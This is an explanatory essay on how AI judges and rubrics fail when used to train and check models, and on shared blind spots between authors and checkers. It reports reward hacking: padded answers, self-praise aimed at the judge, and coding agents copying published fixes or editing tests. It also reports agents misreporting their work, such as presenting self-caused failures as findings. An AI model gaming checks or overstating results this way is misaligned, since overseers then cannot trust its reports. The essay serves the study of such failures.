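The main alternatives also have problems. Reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A developer can also ask an AI judge for a single score without a rubric, but then the judge has no guidance on what matters for that question.

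Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical and science questions, using a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question. It did up to 31% better on HealthBench than a model trained on a judge's rubric-free scores, and up to 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which could favour a model trained on them, but GPQA-Diamond doesn't use rubrics.

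The source of the rubric also mattered. In a separate experiment on HealthBench questions, training on scores given without a rubric resulted in 23.9%, compared with 34.8% for human-written rubrics. Rubrics written by a language model resulted in 35.9% when the model was given a good answer to work from, and 32.0% when it was not.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes the more direct comparison and favours checklists. But it also reports that in initial experiments, models trained to complete a checklist sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself.

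### When the judge misapplies the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of failure. The judge may credit an answer with something it doesn't contain, or the judge may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in separate runs on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in another. A panel of three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic regraded the answers without influencing the training. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, and the strong judge agreed on 92% in both.

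Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's apparent new progress was false by the panel's standard. With the strong judge, the share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend.

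The medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% on HealthBench in the first 200 steps, then fell to 27.7% by step 450 even as its training score kept rising. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%.

The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as stated, and accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak judge, in much the same proportions. When larger versions of the model, two and four times the size, were trained with the weak judge, they showed a similar rise in false credits.

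Mahmoud and colleagues also found a cheaper way to tell when real progress has stopped. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In each run this measure closely followed the panel's scores, so it showed when to stop training even though the weak judge's scores kept rising. But it can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because its target is answers written to that rubric.

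### When the rubric omits something

To look for such faults, the researchers compared the medical model's answers to 500 questions before and after training with the strong judge. The three-model panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it compared them without the rubric.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubric. The table includes ratings for HealthBench questions, which the researchers used only for testing.

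| Quality | Medical questions: before | After | HealthBench: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Answers to the medical questions grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They contained more false claims, apparently because they made more claims overall. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria for including something tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims.

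Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this by rewarding inclusion much more than they penalised faults. Across the 12,956 criteria they classified, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% penalised faults or required the judge to check that the content was true. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly wrong.

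Their reward formula does allow for faults. An answer earns a fault's weight by avoiding the fault, and that weight also counts towards the maximum score. In the fever example, a penalty of 3 for padding would reduce the padded answer's score to 7/13, or 0.54, and raise the short one's to 8/13, or 0.62. This would put the answers in the right order, but only if somebody had thought to include padding as a fault.

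### How far to trust this result

The explanation rests on correlations. Nobody rebalanced these rubrics and retrained the model to see whether the harm disappeared. The researchers ran each setting only once, mostly with a 7-billion-parameter model far weaker than current ones.

The reference verdicts also came from a panel of AI models. The panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other, but that test covered individual criteria, not the overall preferences behind the 78.4%. For the overall comparisons, the panel's instructions listed conciseness and relevance among the qualities to rate and called for special attention to false claims, so they emphasised what the rubrics neglected. Patients may well care about the same qualities, but none were consulted.

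Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to faults. That balance could explain why the panel's verdicts with and without those rubrics disagreed less often. But it can't explain why the ratings for correctness and conciseness fell less, because the model had trained on the other rubrics in both cases. The questions must have made some difference too.

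In other settings, rubric training leaves a model better overall even after some reward hacking. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a small chat model this way. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat questions, rose from 61.8% to 70.8%, then fell to an average of 67.4% late in training.

Some criteria on the list rewarded conciseness, but that model's scores on them fell steadily while its total score rose. Xia and colleagues attribute this to these criteria carrying little weight compared with those that rewarded content. They sorted the criteria into five groups, such as factual reliability and communication style, compared the answers within each group separately, and gave the groups equal weight. This raised the late average to 72.5%. The method helped much less in medicine, where the original weights were more even.

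### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. Adding up points lets an answer make up for missing a vital criterion by meeting several easy ones, as the padded answer did.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that ordinary rubric training raised the HealthBench score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 26.6 to 32.1. But the model's score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that doctors had agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether an answer gets the decision right for the user, for instance by stating an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case.

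The incentive was visible before any training, when the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Mentioning an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording could change it.

Their remedy divides the criteria into two to five stages, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what happens next. An answer gets credit for a stage only if it meets all its criteria. Each stage also has a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the credit whatever else the answer contains.

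Suppose the fever rubric puts urgent care and the definition of a fever in one group and the other four items in another, with each group worth 5 points. The padded answer fails the first group and passes the second, and the short answer does the reverse, so both score 0.5. Grouping removes the padded answer's lead but doesn't put the short answer ahead. If the second group also has a clause that cancels its credit when home-care advice replaces a referral, the padded answer scores 0 and the short one still scores 0.5.

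The table shows how several versions of the reward affected the medical model. All the scores come from an AI judge.

| Training | Doctors' held-out criteria | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers about 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

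Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. This is good evidence that the weighted sum causes some of the loss. Most of the loss remained, so omitted criteria may still be important. The paper's own explanation for the rest is that the group scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the total.

The judge did about as well giving one overall score after reading the whole list as it did using the new groups and failure clauses. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results with a single overall score. For these tasks, a rubric may therefore work better as a guide to the judge's weighing than as a replacement for it.

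The damage also depended on the subject. Scores on similar held-out tests fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

### Revising the criteria during training

A developer can also add criteria as new faults appear. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compare answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version. A language model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria, usually about eight per question. Models trained this way did up to 8% better than models trained on fixed rubrics.

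The method may catch habits that nobody would expect in advance. Rezaei and colleagues mention one in which a model praises its own answer, with phrases like "The following advice is the most relevant", and the judge accepts the praise. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), scores fell when a judge regraded answers with instructions to ignore similar claims of correctness. In one of the paper's training runs, all eight answers to a question eventually received full marks in 41.2% of cases. The rubric then doesn't separate the answers, so any differences in reward come from other terms, such as a length penalty.

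Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason to keep adding criteria. They write the true quality U of an answer as the sum of a listed and an unlisted part:

U = Σ(listed) wₖhₖ + Σ(unlisted) wₖhₖ

If quality is a weighted sum of criteria and training uses only the listed ones, the resulting error in each training step is provably at most proportional to the total weight of the unlisted ones. Adding an important criterion to the list therefore lowers the upper limit on the error. The proof doesn't show which qualities will suffer, and grouping the criteria abandons its assumption that quality is a weighted sum.

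Several other projects revise rubrics during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) does so for a model that writes research reports, because a fixed rubric can't respond to new evidence or behaviour. Chen and colleagues explain that *DR Tulu* keeps adding rules against new exploits. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes rubrics with loopholes from rubrics that fail to cover a new exploit. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors to revise criteria while preserving the original requirements.

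These methods restore some of the revision that a fixed checker lacks, because new criteria are drawn from the outputs, as they were by the people who used EvalGen. But a language model usually determines what counts as a fault, so a problem it doesn't recognise won't become a criterion.

Another approach keeps the rubric as it is but makes it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria, typically 30% to 50%, at each training step, so that no single shortcut earns points every time. GPT-4o-mini served as the judge during training, and a stronger judge regraded answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% in medicine and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. Random omission raised the stronger judge's scores late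 in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science.

Randomly omitting criteria slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 with about half the criteria left out. Stopping at the peak would have worked better than continuing with either method. The model peaked at 67.5% with the full rubric, but averaged 57.4% late in training with random omission. To recognise the peak, a developer needs a better judge, which in this study cost 20 times as much to run, or a measure such as the one from Mahmoud and colleagues. Random omission also can't protect a quality that no criterion mentions.

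### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one AI agent write a bad answer that earns full marks. In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it earns full credit under a rubric that checks only the name. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another agent revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds.

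The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. The original rubrics scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, and the revised ones 77.1%, counting ties as half. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 in one test, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria. When an agent was asked to describe possible weaknesses without writing a bad answer, accuracy rose to only 71.7%, so having an actual case to judge seems to help, as it does with reviewers.

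The revised rubrics also improved training, giving the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models and five measures, though often by a small margin. One AI judge confirmed the faults and another graded the trained models, so anything both judges tend to miss could have gone undetected.

A rubric can also require something false. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested this with questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One required a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection, so the model that wrote the rubric set the probability at 0.0%. An answer giving that figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence supported no figure scored 36. A human expert would probably have made an exception to the requirement for a number.

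Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such questions. An AI attacker that could read each rubric tried to write a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as an honest one. It succeeded on 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. On a harder set of 45 questions, telling three of the models to reward faithful use of evidence reduced the attacker's success, but the attacker still succeeded on 22% to 49% of them. It never succeeded on those 45 questions when the rubrics followed a written account of what the evidence allowed.

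These rates depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model, the success rate for the same 45 answers was 33%, 67% or 76%. A model in training usually can't read the rubric, so it would have to produce such an answer by chance before training could reinforce it.

### Passing tests without solving the task

Training a coding agent on test results alone does not reward it for closing the gap that METR found between passing tests and satisfying maintainers. The agent may even learn to pass the tests without solving the task.

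*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model trained partly on repairing software, describes agents that found a published fix and built their patches from it. The patches passed the tests, but the agents hadn't worked out the repair from the bug report and the code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other shortcuts, including changing the tests and writing code that works only for the visible tests.

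Some of these shortcuts work because the tests are too weak, but others would work even with perfect tests, because tests check the finished patch and not how the agent produced it. Developers can remove leaked solutions and protect the test files. In the secured environment that *The Verification Horizon* examined, attempts involving several of these shortcuts passed less often than attempts in general. But securing the environment beforehand can't prevent every shortcut, since some depend on how the agent searches for information while it works.

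Whether copying a fix is cheating also depends on context that the tests don't capture. A maintainer who wants the bug gone may be glad to receive a published fix if the licence allows it, but a developer who wants the model to learn debugging has to reject the same patch.

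## Checkers in daily use: shared errors and cases nobody escalates

Most people who use AI checkers never train a model against one. They have an AI system write some code or a report, ask the same system or a similar one whether the result is good, and use it if the answer is yes. A separate human reviewer may have two things the AI checker lacks: blind spots that differ from the author's, and a readiness to say that a case doesn't fit the rules because nobody had anything like it in mind when writing them.

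### What independence is worth

Suppose an author misses 10% of the possible faults in a piece of work, and a checker also misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, the checker overlooks a tenth of what the author overlooked, and 1% of the faults get through. If they miss exactly the same faults, 10% get through and the check has achieved nothing, although the checker still catches 90% of faults when someone tests it separately.

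Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If the author misses a share a of the faults, the checker misses a share c, and φ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

a·c + φ·√(a(1−a)·c(1−c))

With both shares at 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09φ. At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of the faults get through. A weaker checker that misses 30% of faults, but independently of the author, lets through only 3%. The weaker checker is better when the stronger one's correlation with the author is above about 0.22, so a firm that compares checkers only by accuracy can pick the wrong one.

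Monperrus proposes that several agents agree before a change is accepted, but extra checkers help only with faults that at least one of them can detect. Suppose the author leaves 100 faults, no copy of the model can detect 20 of them, and each checker independently catches 90% of the other 80. One checker leaves 28 faults, two leave about 21, and ten still leave 20.

### How often models err together

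*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced a match at most about a third of the time. A checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the author's would therefore notice a problem in only 40% of the cases where both are wrong.

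Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and designs. Having one company's model check another's may therefore help less than people hope. Some of the similarity in errors probably comes from the questions, since accurate models get mainly hard questions wrong, and a hard question often has one wrong answer that is especially tempting, perhaps to people too.

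*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy.

An AI judge is more similar to itself than to any other model, and several studies have found that judges favour their own outputs. This bias is hard to measure, since a good model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. In 2025, Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues accounted for this by comparing nine AI judges' scores with expert human ratings of more than 5,000 answers. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored their own answers higher than the experts' ratings justified. They also favoured answers from other models made by the same company.

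Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, also in 2025, tested models' preference for their own answers on maths, factual and coding questions with known answers. Stronger models were usually right to prefer their own answers, but when they were wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to stick with the wrong answer. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this problem. A hypothetical strong model that errs on 5% of questions and prefers its own wrong answer 80% of the time would mislead its user on 4% of questions. A weak one that errs on 20% and prefers its own wrong answer half the time would mislead its user on 10%. The strong model is still the safer judge overall, but its approval is less informative when its own answer is wrong, which is when the user needs a second opinion.

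Hiding who wrote a text may not stop an AI judge from favouring its own. In 2024 Koki Wataoka and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores than people did to text that was predictable to them, whether or not they had written it. If that explains the preference, a judge will also tend to favour text by any model that writes similarly.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The models in those studies are old by now. Epoch AI has more recently tested models on the kinds of work its own staff do, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

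Epoch wrote a rubric for the standard it expects of employees, and a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that the models may have met the easier items, so the score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. If a person had submitted any of the work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions.

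The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1, for instance, had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart cluttered with information, while a designer given the same task made a simple one. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to convey an unwritten standard by adding a few good examples to a prompt, though training on thousands of examples might work better.

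In research tasks, the models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out. Hong reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet Epoch's standard either.

Epoch's scores measure how well models do the work, but a model that falls short of Epoch's standard may also be a poor judge of its own draft. It might rate the draft above better human work because it is biased towards its own output, or because it can't recognise better work, which would also explain why it didn't produce any. In either case, asking it to review the draft probably wouldn't bring the draft up to that standard. A different model might do better, but only if it doesn't have the same weakness.

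Eleven tasks at one organisation are a small sample, and the people who set the standard also did the grading. Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, so the scores leave out some of the work that models already do well. For example, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

### Passing a case to a person

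When a checker is unsure, it can abstain and pass the case to a person, which is called escalation. Suppose a wrong verdict on an expense claim costs the firm $60, and having Ruth look at the claim costs $6. The checker should escalate whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%, because the expected cost of deciding is then more than $6.

This works only if the checker's confidence is accurate. If it reports 95% confidence on a group of claims but gets only 70% of them right, it will decide them all itself. The expected cost is $18 a claim, three times the cost of asking Ruth.

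Ruth's two unusual claims show why a checker's confidence can be a poor guide to which claims to escalate. The storm claim clearly breaks the written policy and the three dinners clearly meet it, so a checker that applies only the policy can be confident about both. The checker could also escalate claims that look unlike earlier ones, which might catch the storm claim but not the dinners, because each dinner looks ordinary by itself.

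AI judges tend to be overconfident. In a 2025 study, Zailong Tian and colleagues found that judges reported substantially more confidence than their accuracy justified. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) found a similar problem with common ways of estimating how likely a judge is to agree with people, and proposed a different method. The judge sees several sets of examples of people's choices and imitates a different annotator each time. If the imitated annotators mostly agree, the method treats the judge as confident.

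The researchers then use a sample of human verdicts to find how confident a model must be to reach a chosen level of agreement with people. If a model is less confident than that, the case goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the system abstains. On one set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people when it judged every case. The new method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the cases, even with much cheaper models judging some of them.

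That is a good result for familiar cases. But the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the sample used to set the threshold, so it no longer holds if a new kind of claim appears. It also covers only agreement with people, so it can't reveal mistakes that people and the judge both make.

Developers can also discourage abstention without meaning to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", which makes guessing the better strategy. OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions:

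| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A test that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini slightly above the more cautious model, though o4-mini made almost three times as many mistakes. Even the more cautious model was wrong on more than half of the questions it attempted. These questions tested recall rather than the ability to judge someone else's work, but a developer who rewards an AI judge only for matching human verdicts creates the same incentive to guess.

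Newer models can still fail to notice that something is wrong. In Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on how much text they could generate too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own setup had caused them. A colleague who saw so many blank runs would probably have asked why. GPT-6 Astra had no reason to ask for help because it treated the blanks as a discovery.

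Reports of success can hide failures in a similar way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to discover a training technique as useful as one recently published by human researchers. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments but achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gains. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise". If the person in charge reads only the agent's summary, they are unlikely to look more closely at an overstated result.

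### What the remaining reviewers look at

The time saved by automating routine checks doesn't necessarily go to the problems that matter most. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers with AI help raised more minor problems but no more serious ones. The paper recounts that continuous integration was attractive because maintainers could concentrate on matters such as design once machines had run the tests. For the future, it proposes that reviewers supervise AI agents and keep control of the key decisions.

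Tests are one place where human attention could be valuable. A reviewer who reads a test is reviewing the checker, and can ask whether it would fail if the program were wrong. In 2018 Davide Spadini and colleagues published a study of how reviewers discuss test code on Gerrit, a platform that requires review before a change goes in. In *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated much of that study with six large projects on GitHub. They sorted 770 comments on test files, half from the year before each project adopted GitHub Actions, which runs tests and other checks automatically, and half from the year after.

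| What the comment was about | Gerrit, 2018 study | GitHub, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Improving test code that already works | 35% | 54.8% |
| Understanding the code | 32% | 20.4% |
| Social remarks, such as approval | 11% | 8.6% |
| Defects | 9% | 5.5% |
| Sharing knowledge | 4% | 4.2% |

The GitHub reviewers seem to have paid more attention to polishing the tests and less to whether the tests were right. Sun and colleagues describe many of the improvements as superficial, such as changes to formatting and names. But the improvement category also includes gaps in test coverage, and pointing out that an important case is untested is not superficial.

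The two studies cover different projects, years and platforms, so comparing them can't show that automation made reviewers less thorough. They may also have sorted comments differently, because the original study didn't publish detailed definitions of its categories. Sun and colleagues wrote their own definitions, and the two people applying them to a trial set agreed only 51% of the time at first and 77% after six rounds.

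The timing doesn't fit well either. Suggestions for improvement made up about 56% of the GitHub comments before the projects adopted GitHub Actions and about 53% afterwards, so the large difference from Gerrit was already there. Defect comments halved, from 28 to 14, but the overall mix of topics didn't change significantly (p = 0.184). The earlier period also had some automation. Kamalı and colleagues cite 2010s research in which more than 90% of the GitHub projects studied already used some form of continuous integration.

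There is better evidence of an effect on how often reviewers commented on tests at all. In two of the six projects, Pandas and Spark, the typical share of changed test files that received a comment dropped when the project adopted GitHub Actions, and in Spark it kept falling. In three others, the share was close to zero throughout. Across all six projects, reviewers' attention didn't shift significantly between tests and the rest of the code. When the researchers left out Visual Studio Code, whose reviewers had hardly ever commented on tests, attention did shift away from tests.

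Reviewers on GitHub often say nothing if they are satisfied, so a file without comments may still have been read carefully. When a change included both tests and other code, 73% of the test files received no comment, but so did 64% of the other files. To find out whether reviewers stop reading tests, someone would have to record which files they open, or plant faults in the tests and count how many they catch.

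### People share blind spots too

Human reviewers aren't independent of authors or of each other either. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 students at two universities separately wrote a program to the same specification. Every program was right on more than 99% of a million test inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than if their errors had been independent. Some parts of the problem were harder, and different students made mistakes in the same places.

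Differences in difficulty alone can produce this overlap. Suppose two people each miss 2% of easy faults and 18% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each person misses 10% overall. Both miss the same fault in 0.04% of easy cases and 3.24% of hard ones, or 1.64% on average, well above the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall.

Experts can also share a blind spot because they are all looking for the same thing. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Vo and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a typical nodule, into one set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report seeing it. If two of the 24, chosen at random, had read the scans as a pair, there would have been a 69% chance that both missed it. Most of the radiologists never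 got as far as deciding whether to mention the gorilla, because they hadn't noticed it.

People also approve work without reading it properly. Suppose a human reviewer makes errors unrelated to the author's and catches 90% of faults when reading carefully, but reads only 30% of changes that way and approves the rest without checking them. This reviewer catches 27% of the faults the author missed, so 7.3% of all possible faults get through. The AI checker with a correlation of 0.5 lets through 5.5%, because it examines every change. The person does better only by reading more than half of the changes carefully. People who have seen the checker approve a change may read less of it, and those who rarely review unaided may lose some of their skill.

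To measure these things, an organisation could collect faults that its authors, human or AI, have missed, put them into otherwise ordinary work, and record which ones each checker and each reviewer catches. The faults should be real ones, because a checker may catch faults invented for the test and still miss the same things the authors miss. Some of the cases should also fall outside the written rules, and checkers and reviewers should get credit for asking a question about them instead of returning a verdict. A reviewer who catches fewer faults than the checker may still be worth keeping if the checker misses those faults.
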